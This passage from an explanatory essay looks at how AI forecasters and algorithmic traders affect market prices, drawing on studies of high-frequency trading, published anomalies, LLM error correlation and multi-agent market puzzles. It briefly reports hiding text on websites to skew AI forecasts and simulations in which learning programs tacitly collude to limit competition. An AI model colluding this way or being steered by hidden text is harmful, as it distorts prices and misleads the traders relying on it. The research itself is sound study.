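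Algorithms could now see new prices at once, and electronic messages for the most active shares rose by about 50%. In the largest fifth of companies, half the gap between quoted buying and selling prices narrowed by 0.50 basis points, roughly a tenth. The gap narrowed because people with outdated offers lost less to better-informed traders, presumably as algorithms cancel those offers faster than people do. Hendershott and colleagues found no significant effect for smaller companies, but most of those switched last, which left few shares to compare them with.

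The firms that post offers kept part of the gain, as their revenue per trade rose. This surprised Hendershott and colleagues, who had expected algorithms to compete it away. Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023) found something similar in a laboratory in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*. Replacing some human traders with algorithms that post offers raised the total gains from trade, and the increase went to the algorithms.

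Fast traders also move prices in the right direction. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2013), in *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, studied 26 high-frequency trading firms and 120 shares on the Nasdaq exchange in 2008 and 2009. They split each share's price into two parts:

$$p_t = m_t + s_t, \qquad m_t = m_{t-1} + w_t$$

Here $m_t$ is the lasting part of the price, which changes only when new information ($w_t$) arrives, and $s_t$ is a pricing error that fades. The firms tended to buy when the lasting part was about to rise and when the error had made the price too low. In large companies' stocks, $10,000 of unexpected net buying by the firms was associated with a lasting price rise of 0.21 basis points.

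But high-frequency traders' trades predicted prices only three or four seconds ahead. Much of what these firms knew came from public news and the order book, so prices would probably have adjusted soon without them. Brogaard and colleagues point out that the data can't show how other people would have traded if these firms hadn't existed. The firms' importance has grown since then. Later research presented at Imperial College London attributes 60–80% of prices' movement toward their new level to these firms, mostly through the offers they post.

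### Anomalies that everybody can read about

Finance journals have published many simple ways to predict which shares will do better, such as looking for companies whose shares are cheap relative to their assets. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff followed 97 of these predictors. For each one, they formed a portfolio by buying the fifth of shares predicted to do best and shorting the fifth predicted to do worst.

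By their estimates, a trader who put $10,000 on each side of the trade made about $58 a month during the years the original researchers had studied. Between the end of that data and publication, the trade made $43 a month, or 26% less. After publication it made about $25 a month, or 58% less than in the original period.

The first fall mostly reflects luck. Researchers who try enough variables will find some that worked by accident, and these stop working in new data. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that luck could explain, because some traders had read drafts before publication. That leaves at least 32 percentage points as the effect of publication. Trading volume in the affected shares also rose after publication, as did short selling of those that researchers had identified as overpriced, so traders were probably acting on what they had read.

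About 42% of the original return survived publication, or 3% a year before trading costs. McLean and Pontiff found that returns held up better where the shares were hard to trade or their prices moved a lot for reasons unrelated to the wider market. A cautious fund bets less as the expected return falls, and less on shares whose swings it can't offset with other positions, so funds stop trading on a mispricing before it is gone. Some of the remaining return may also be a reward for risk, which publication would not remove.

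Newer discoveries seem to fade more. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, on the website of the investment firm CFM, estimates how much of a strategy's Sharpe ratio disappears after the period in which researchers found it. The estimated loss is five percentage points higher for each later year of publication, so a strategy published in 2010 would lose 50 points more than one published in 2000. Faster copying could explain this, but so could researchers testing more variables and publishing more chance results.

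Trading with language models has already followed this cycle on a small scale. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang asked models such as ChatGPT whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. The answers predicted the next day's returns, especially for smaller companies and after bad news, which suggests that investors had been slow to absorb the news. Profits from trading on the answers fell as more investors adopted the models.

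Publishing a trading strategy is probably the closest precedent for an AI forecast that everybody can see. Publication took years to remove perhaps a third of the average mispricing, even though anyone with a computer and a brokerage account could try the trades.

### Does anybody still do the research?

Fast traders mostly react to information that already exists. Someone else has to find out, for example, that a company's new product isn't selling, and that person might earn less when algorithms are monitoring trades.

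Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, measured how much of a company's news reaches its share price before it reports its earnings. Suppose a share goes from $100 to $110 over the month that ends just after the report. If it had already reached $107 the day before the report, the price contained most of the news. Across 54,879 quarterly observations of individual shares, prices before earnings reports contained 9–13% less information for each standard deviation of extra algorithmic trading.

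Companies with more algorithmic trading may differ in other ways, so a randomized experiment is better evidence. In 2016 the Securities and Exchange Commission raised the *tick*, the smallest step by which a price can change, from one cent to five for 1,200 randomly chosen smaller companies. This made rapid trading in and out more expensive. Charles Lee and Edward Watts found that algorithmic trading fell by almost 11% more in these shares than in a control group, according to *The Fast and the Incurious* (Andrews, 2021). Searches for the companies' filings on the regulator's website rose sharply, especially in the weeks before earnings reports, and share prices began to reflect more of the earnings news before its release. A larger tick also changes what slower traders pay and earn, so the drop in algorithmic trading may not fully explain these effects.

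Lee's explanation is that algorithms take some of the profit from other traders' research. A fund that has done its research buys in small pieces over hours or days, and an algorithm that recognizes the pattern can buy alongside it without doing any research. In the earlier example of the EU contract, based on Kyle's model, a lone informed trader earned $25. An algorithm that detects and matches the order acts like a second informed trader and cuts the first one's earnings to $11.11, which reduces the incentive to do the research.

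| Cost of the research | Trader's profit, no copier | Trader's profit, one copier | What happens to the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $5.00 | −$8.89 | Stays at 40 cents, because nobody does the research |
| $8 | $17.00 | $3.11 | Rises to 46.7 cents instead of 45 |

The copier drives out the only informed trader when research is expensive, but if research is cheap enough to stay profitable despite copying, the copier's extra buying brings the price closer to the asset's value. So if AI makes research cheap, the harm that Weller and Lee describe should shrink, at least for the kind of research that AI can do.

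Canadian data cast doubt on whether the harm was ever large. Garriott and Riordan (2020), in *Trading on Long-Term Information*, studied 307 shares in Toronto from 2005 to 2015. They identified accounts that had repeatedly built large positions in the right direction before surprising earnings reports. These investors' combined profits before large surprises rose in almost a straight line to 3 billion Canadian dollars. Prices were no more or less informative for shares with more short-term trading, even by Weller's measure.

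The informed investors protected themselves by spreading their trades over weeks and buying when other people were trading heavily. Most of their orders were offers for other traders to accept. The short-term traders who were expected to exploit them often lost on these trades, selling to them before good news and buying from them before bad news.

This is only partly reassuring. Garriott and Riordan chose the accounts because they had been right, so investors who gave up on research wouldn't appear among them. Prices also reflected little of the news in advance, with about 80% of the movement coming in the week of the report or the week after. On this account, the investors doing research did well because they hid what they knew. An AI system that got better at recognizing their trades would make prices more accurate and bring back the problem Lee describes.

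Over longer periods the evidence for large companies is more favorable. Jennie Bai, Thomas Philippon and Alexi Savov found in 2016 that, since 1960, the market values of S&P 500 companies relative to their assets had become better predictors of the companies' earnings three to five years later. Much of that period came before algorithmic trading, so algorithmic trading can't explain all of the improvement. Maryam Farboodi and colleagues reported in 2022 that the gains came from large, fast-growing companies. Investors had far more data and computing power than before, and seem to have used them mostly on the shares in which they could invest the most money.

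Poor prices may also matter outside the market, because managers use share prices to judge whether to expand. Yan (2019) found that companies' investment follows their share prices less closely when algorithms do more of the trading, and that those companies later perform worse.

### One very good forecaster

Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, has come closer than anyone to having a superhuman price forecaster. Bradford Cornell calculated in 2020 that $100 invested in its Medallion fund in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million before fees by the end of 2018, a return of 63.3% a year for 31 years, with no losing year. The fund's returns tended to move slightly against the market, so they weren't a reward for taking market risk. Cornell concluded that no theory of efficient markets could explain them.

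Nobody could have left $20 million in Medallion to compound at 63.3% a year, because it would have become about $80 trillion by 2018, more than twice the value of the whole American stock market. Renaissance kept the fund at around $10 billion in later years by paying out profits, and had closed it to outsiders by the mid-2000s. The firm's funds for outsiders hold much more money and trade more slowly. In 2020 Medallion gained about 76%, while the main fund for outsiders lost roughly a fifth.

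Because Renaissance keeps its trades secret, nobody has measured Medallion's overall effect on prices, but it was probably small. A trader with good forecasts and no rivals earns the most by correcting only part of each mispricing, as the insider does in Kyle's model, and a fund that pays out its profits every year has decided that correcting more would not be profitable. Renaissance also published nothing for others to copy, so Medallion's success didn't spread as a published finding would.

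The falling returns of the daily strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated suggest that simpler pricing errors shrank over the same years. Medallion kept earning as much as before, presumably from patterns that other traders had not found. If one firm owned a superhuman AI forecaster and kept it private, markets might look much as they did then, with slightly more accurate prices and extraordinary returns for that one firm.

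### Readers instead of racers

AI forecasters won't win the races in London. FutureSearch's $8 forecast took five minutes, about 40 million times as long as a typical race. When an AI forecaster starts to buy a heavily traded share, fast machines may profit from its orders as they do from a pension fund's. The forecaster's owner would have to trade patiently, like the investors in Toronto.

Earlier trading algorithms also needed many repeated trades. According to Gregory Zuckerman's history of Renaissance, one of its leaders said that the firm was right on 50.75% of its trades. If wins and losses are the same size, it takes nearly 18,000 independent trades to distinguish that record from luck with a t-statistic of 2. A fund can make that many in a day. But Medallion could not have used price history to predict whether a particular country would join the European Union by 2029, because that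 is a one-time event. A language model can read the treaty drafts and the coalition agreement, and do the same for the next question without anybody building a new model.

The difference could matter most for small companies, which mostly missed the earlier gains. In Brogaard and colleagues' sample, the average large company had $187 million of trading a day on Nasdaq, and the average small one had $1.2 million. Suppose an investor buys 1% of a day's volume for 20 days and earns 1% on the money because of the research. The profit is about $373,000 for the large company and $2,400 for the small one. Hiring an analyst for $20,000 a month would be profitable only for the large company, while an AI system that can do the work for $100 would be profitable for both.

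Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth analyzed 664 laboratory markets in 2021 and found, as Galanis recounts, that prices reflected nearly all the public information but less than half of traders' private information. An AI forecaster should get far more out of public documents than people have, but it would still lack information that nobody has released.

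## What happens when many traders use similar AI forecasters?

Competition between well-informed traders brings a price closer to their forecast. In the earlier example based on Kyle's model, a lone trader who knows that the EU contract is worth 50 cents moves its price from 40 cents to 45, while nine such traders move it to 49. If anyone could buy a superhuman forecast for a few dollars, thousands of traders might use one. The price would then be almost exactly right, but each trader would earn next to nothing, so it isn't obvious why anyone would keep paying for forecasts.

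### If prices were perfect, nobody would do research

Grossman and Stiglitz turned this puzzle into a proof in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Suppose the price of the EU contract always equaled the best forecast. A trader who paid $8 for that forecast would get a number that everyone else could read on the exchange for free, so nobody would pay. But then the price would no longer reflect any forecast, and the first person to buy one could profit from it, so neither situation can last.

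Their model settles between the two. A share will be worth $\theta + \varepsilon$. Anyone can pay a cost $c$ to learn $\theta$, and nobody can learn $\varepsilon$. Traders who know that $\theta$ is high buy, which raises the price. Everyone else knows that a high price may mean good news, but the number of shares for sale also varies at random, so the price may be high only because few are on offer. As more people pay for the forecast, the others can infer more of it from the price, and the advantage of having paid shrinks. People stop buying forecasts when the advantage is worth exactly what it costs. At that point

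$$\frac{\text{uncertainty of someone who sees only the price}}{\text{uncertainty of someone who bought the forecast}} = e^{ac}$$

where uncertainty means the standard deviation of the share's value and $a$ measures how much traders dislike risk. Suppose the forecast leaves a standard deviation of $10, and $a$ is 0.001. (That describes someone who would only just accept an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $490.) If the forecast costs $100, the best estimate that others can make from the price is typically $4.70 away from it. If it costs $8, the gap is $1.27, and if it costs eight cents, the gap is 13 cents. Research has to become a hundred times cheaper to make the gap ten times smaller, which is also how costs limited corrections in thin markets.

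In this model, more noise doesn't make prices less accurate, because it makes the forecast more valuable, and the additional people who buy it exactly offset the noise. By the same logic, AI forecasters could drive away most of the noise traders without making prices less accurate, as long as some noise remained.

### The best case for efficient markets

The amount of inefficiency that remains depends on the cost of research, which AI could make very low. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices reveal most of what informed traders know when information costs little. In their model, everyone buys the forecast once its cost falls below a certain positive level.

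If many traders used similar AI forecasters, many of the obstacles in earlier sections would weaken. A well-informed trader needed a lot of capital because other people kept offering the EU contract at 40 cents. If those people had the same forecast, they would stop selling at 40, and nobody would have to spend money to hold the price at 50. Margin calls and nervous clients would also matter less, since fewer people would be pushing prices the wrong way.

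Prices might become accurate even without trades. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a *no-trade theorem* in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). Suppose everyone already holds what they want, so nobody needs to hedge or bets for fun. Suppose also that everyone interprets evidence in the same way, and that they all know this about each other. Someone then offers 45 cents for a contract that has been trading at 40. A careful buyer would only do this with news that makes the contract worth more than 45 cents, so the owner should keep it. They don't trade, but both can tell from the offer alone that 40 cents was too low.

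But a market with no trading may not survive. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, trade falls to zero once the forecast is cheap enough for everyone to buy, and they point out that running a market costs money. An exchange that earns fees on trades would lose its income, and market makers would have little reason to post offers. In a comment thread on Astral Codex Ten, a high-frequency trader said that nobody really knows what a market predicts when buyers offer at most 20% and sellers ask at least 80%.

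Real markets are far from this limit. People will still bet on football for fun, and Japanese insurers will still hedge their dollars. Traders may also disagree about which AI system to trust, which would violate the theorem's assumption that they interpret evidence the same way. Both results are mathematical, not empirical, and they leave out several things that could go wrong when many traders use similar systems.

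### Too many traders with the same idea

Jeremy Stein, a Harvard economist, argued in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency* (2009) that traders often can't tell how many others are making the same trade. In the EU example, nine informed traders who know about each other buy 100 contracts each. If each instead thinks no one else has the forecast, each buys 500. Their 4,500 contracts push the price to 85 cents, and each trader loses $175 because the contracts are worth 50 cents.

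A trader with a forecast can avoid this by placing an order to buy only below 50 cents. Stein was more worried about strategies with no such limit, like buying shares that have recently risen because they tend to keep rising for a while. Traders who follow this rule have no estimate of what a share is worth. When too many of them buy, they push the price up further, and the rise leads them to buy more.

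Better AI should reduce the crowding that comes from trading rules that don't estimate value, if it replaces those rules with estimates of value. It may not help when traders who hold the same assets all have to sell at once, as quantitative funds seem to have done in August 2007. Similar forecasters would lead their users to similar positions, so a forced sale by one fund would hurt more of the others.

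### Everyone wrong together

A limit of 50 cents protects traders only if 50% is a good forecast. Traders' mistakes partly cancel out in the price when they use different methods, but not when they use the same model.

Suppose there are $N$ forecasters, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is $\rho$. Averaging their forecasts is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

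$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten forecasts is only as accurate as the average of 1.8 independent ones, and the average of a million is only as accurate as the average of two. If each forecast is typically wrong by ten percentage points, the average of ten independent forecasts is wrong by about three. The average of a million forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 is wrong by about seven.

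Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested a market in which every trader used the same model. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, traded with an automated market maker on questions with one right and one wrong answer. Each agent started with $100 and bet when it was more confident in its answer than the price implied. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, which made the ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The market picked the right answer about 68% of the time, compared with 70% for a single agent working alone. A market with 40 agents did no better.

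Part of the similarity came from training. Developers often finish training a language model with *preference optimization*, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. In one family of 70-billion-parameter models, this step raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68% to 78%. Models from different developers were somewhat less alike, with a correlation of 0.40, but ten such agents would still count as only 2.2 independent ones.

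These numbers may not carry over to forecasting. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which makes models trained on similar text more likely to make the same mistakes. The agents were also far too confident in their answers, at 90–100%. Metaculus's pool of all 274 bots was weak as well, but that could be because many of the bots were weak.

Better models would help even if their errors were more alike. Begin and colleagues cite a survey of over 350 language models in which errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. Suppose better models cut the typical error from ten points to four while the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The error left after averaging many forecasts would still fall from about seven points to less than four. Traders can also profit by avoiding the common mistake. If every popular model gives the EU contract 58%, the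 price matches, and the best forecast is 50%, a trader who has done independent research can buy NO at 42 cents and earn eight cents on average.

A shared model is also an easier target for manipulation. One commenter in the Astral Codex Ten thread expected political campaigns to hide text on websites to raise AI estimates of their chances. Another replied that models trained to forecast quickly learn to check a claim against several sources. That should stop crude tricks, but if most traders use one model, a trick that does work will mislead most of them at once.

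### Can AI agents work out what other traders know?

AI forecasters that all read the same documents still need to learn from people who know something else, and in a market they can do that only by watching prices. The puzzles that Galanis gave to groups of three AI agents, mentioned earlier, tested this ability. The agents' clues came from three hidden facts, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the agents took turns to trade:

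| Puzzle | YES pays if | Each agent knows | Actual facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two facts are yes | one fact | all yes |
| Medium | all three are yes | one fact | two yes, one no |
| Hard | all three are yes | one fact | all yes |
| Very hard | exactly two are yes | two facts | all yes |

In the hard puzzle, the first agent knows that one fact is a yes, so the chance that the other two are also yes is 25%. If it moves the price to 25 cents, the second agent can infer that the first fact is a yes, because a no would have sent the price to zero. The second agent knows that its own fact is also a yes, so it moves the price to 50 cents. The third agent infers that the first two facts are yes, knows that the last one is too, and moves the price to a dollar.

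The very hard puzzle requires the agents to learn from a price that doesn't move. The first agent sees that the second and third facts are both yes, so YES pays only if the first is no, and the fair price is 50 cents. The others can infer from that price that the second and third facts aren't both no, since the first agent would then have known that YES was worthless. The second agent also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 50 cents. The third agent sees that the first two facts are yes. If the third were no, the second agent would have known that the second was yes, making exactly two, and raised the price to a dollar. The second agent left the price alone, so all three facts are yes and YES is worth nothing.

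Galanis first ran the puzzles in January 2026 with eight models, of which Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the most capable. In April he repeated them with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the median probability that the January markets put on the true outcome, and compares how often the four most capable January teams and the April teams ended within ten cents of the right price.

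| Puzzle | Median probability on the truth, January | Strongest January teams | April models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | nearly 1 | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | nearly 1 | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | 0.73 | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | 0.50 | 22% | 17% |

On the very hard puzzle, the April models mostly avoided being confidently wrong. Across all the January teams, 30% of these markets ended more than 90 cents from the truth, compared with 10% in April. But the share that finished near 50 cents rose from 38% to 66%. People also struggle with puzzles like this, and Galanis notes that they rarely reason more than two steps about what others know.

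Letting the agents post public comments didn't make prices more accurate, even though three honest comments would have been enough to solve any of the puzzles. The agents' public messages were about half as long as their private notes. The agents revealed more in rounds three, six and nine, the rounds when the market could end, even when they knew it would continue. The first two agents were hardly more open when making their own final trades, although they had nothing to lose by telling the truth then.

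Developers have released stronger models since April, and a model that can follow the reasoning above could solve the puzzle. But the third agent also has to know that the second reasoned correctly. If the second left the price at 50 cents because it was confused, the third would draw the wrong conclusion. An agent that doubts the others may be sensible to stay near 50 cents. So one excellent model isn't enough, although a market of identical excellent models might have an advantage, since each could predict how the others reason. There is no evidence yet on how well AI agents make these inferences on a real exchange.

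### Learning not to compete

Traders with the same forecast could also earn more by not competing. In the EU example, two rivals buy about 333 contracts each, push the price to 46.7 cents and earn $11.11 each. If each bought only 250, the price would stop at 45 cents and each would earn $12.50. Either could then earn more by secretly buying extra. People therefore normally need an agreement to limit their buying, and such an agreement can be illegal.

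Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simple learning programs can learn to collude without an agreement. They simulated a version of Kyle's market in which two traders know exactly what an asset is worth. Each trader is a *Q-learning* program, which keeps a table of how profitable each order size has been in each situation. It usually picks the order size with the best record and sometimes tries another at random, less often over time. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

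When there was little noise, their profits ended up about three quarters of the way from full competition to a perfect cartel, or about 10% above the competitive level. In the EU example, that would leave the price at 45.8 cents instead of 46.7.

The programs had learned to place small orders and to punish large ones. After an unusually large price movement, both traded aggressively for about two rounds, which cost both of them money, and then went back to small orders. Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by hiding the previous price from the programs. Without it, the programs couldn't detect a large order, and the extra profit disappeared.

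When there was a lot of noise, the programs couldn't enforce restraint on each other, but they still traded too little. If a large order happens to meet bad luck, it loses a lot of money, so the program lowers its estimate of that order's value and stops trying it. The estimate is then never corrected, even if the order was a good choice. If a large order meets good luck, the program repeats it until the average result falls to its true value. Over time, the programs abandon large orders. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity," though it raised the programs' combined profits.

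In the Bloomberg column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He argues that there can't be a secret agreement when the Wharton paper says there was none. Whether there was an agreement matters to a court, but the behavior makes prices less accurate whatever it is called.

The size of this reduction depends on the number of traders. Two traders acting as one leave the price less than two cents below the competitive level, but nine would leave it at 45 cents instead of 49, undoing nearly all the benefit of competition. Both kinds of collusion weakened in the simulations as more traders took part, so a market that anyone with an AI system can join should be safer than one with a few large firms.

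These results come from simulations of programs far simpler than a language model, and each simulation took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to stabilize. The EU contract resolves only once, but firms could train their programs in simulated markets before using them. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, writes that the data for a study of real markets aren't readily available.

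Better algorithms would probably eliminate one kind of collusion and strengthen the other. The programs that abandoned large orders were making a mistake that a better learner would correct. But learning to punish rivals takes some skill, and programs with a longer memory colluded more strongly this way. Goldstein's slides also describe a follow-up in which more advanced programs that plan ahead bought together, creating a bubble, and then sold together, causing a crash.

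In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues argued that traders might deliberately keep their basic algorithms, because if one upgraded, the others would have to follow and competition would wipe out everyone's profits. This seems doubtful, because each firm would want to upgrade first. Firms paid for a $300 million cable between Chicago and New York even though they were in the same position.

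### One owner or everyone

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought that the first firm with a superhuman forecaster "will win all the apples" until other firms get their own. Galanis's data give a rough idea of how much this advantage shrinks when competitors improve too. He measured each model's ability with a general index of AI performance. He estimated that a one-point increase in an agent's score raised its earnings by about £10 per market if the other two agents' scores stayed the same, but by only about £3 if all three improved.

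The EU contract shows how prices would differ between these worlds. It starts at 40 cents, and its best forecast is 50%.

| What the AI forecaster says | One trader has it | Nine rivals have it | Nine have it and act as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, which is right | 45 cents | 49 cents | 45 cents |
| 58%, which is too high | 49 cents | 56 cents | 49 cents |

When many traders compete using the same forecaster, prices improve if the forecast is right, but if it is wrong, almost the whole error ends up in the price. Competition among nine traders whose systems made independent mistakes would provide most of the benefit without this problem. Careful traders would also reduce the problem by combining the forecast with the market price, as Alur and colleagues did at Bridgewater.

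If everyone had the forecaster, including the people who used to sell at 40 cents, the price would go to the forecast with hardly any trading. The forecast would still leave out information that isn't in any document the forecaster can read. Another commenter in the thread described investors who count cars in parking lots, visit factories in person and file requests for government records. AI doesn't make a factory visit much cheaper, so Grossman and Stiglitz's argument still applies to such visits. Suppose a visit costs $2,000 and the fund that pays for it can tolerate bets a hundred times larger than the trader in the first example could. By their formula, the estimates of people who see only the price would typically be about $2 away from the fund's estimate of the share's value. If the fund could have learned the same thing from an $8 AI forecast, the gap would be 13 cents.
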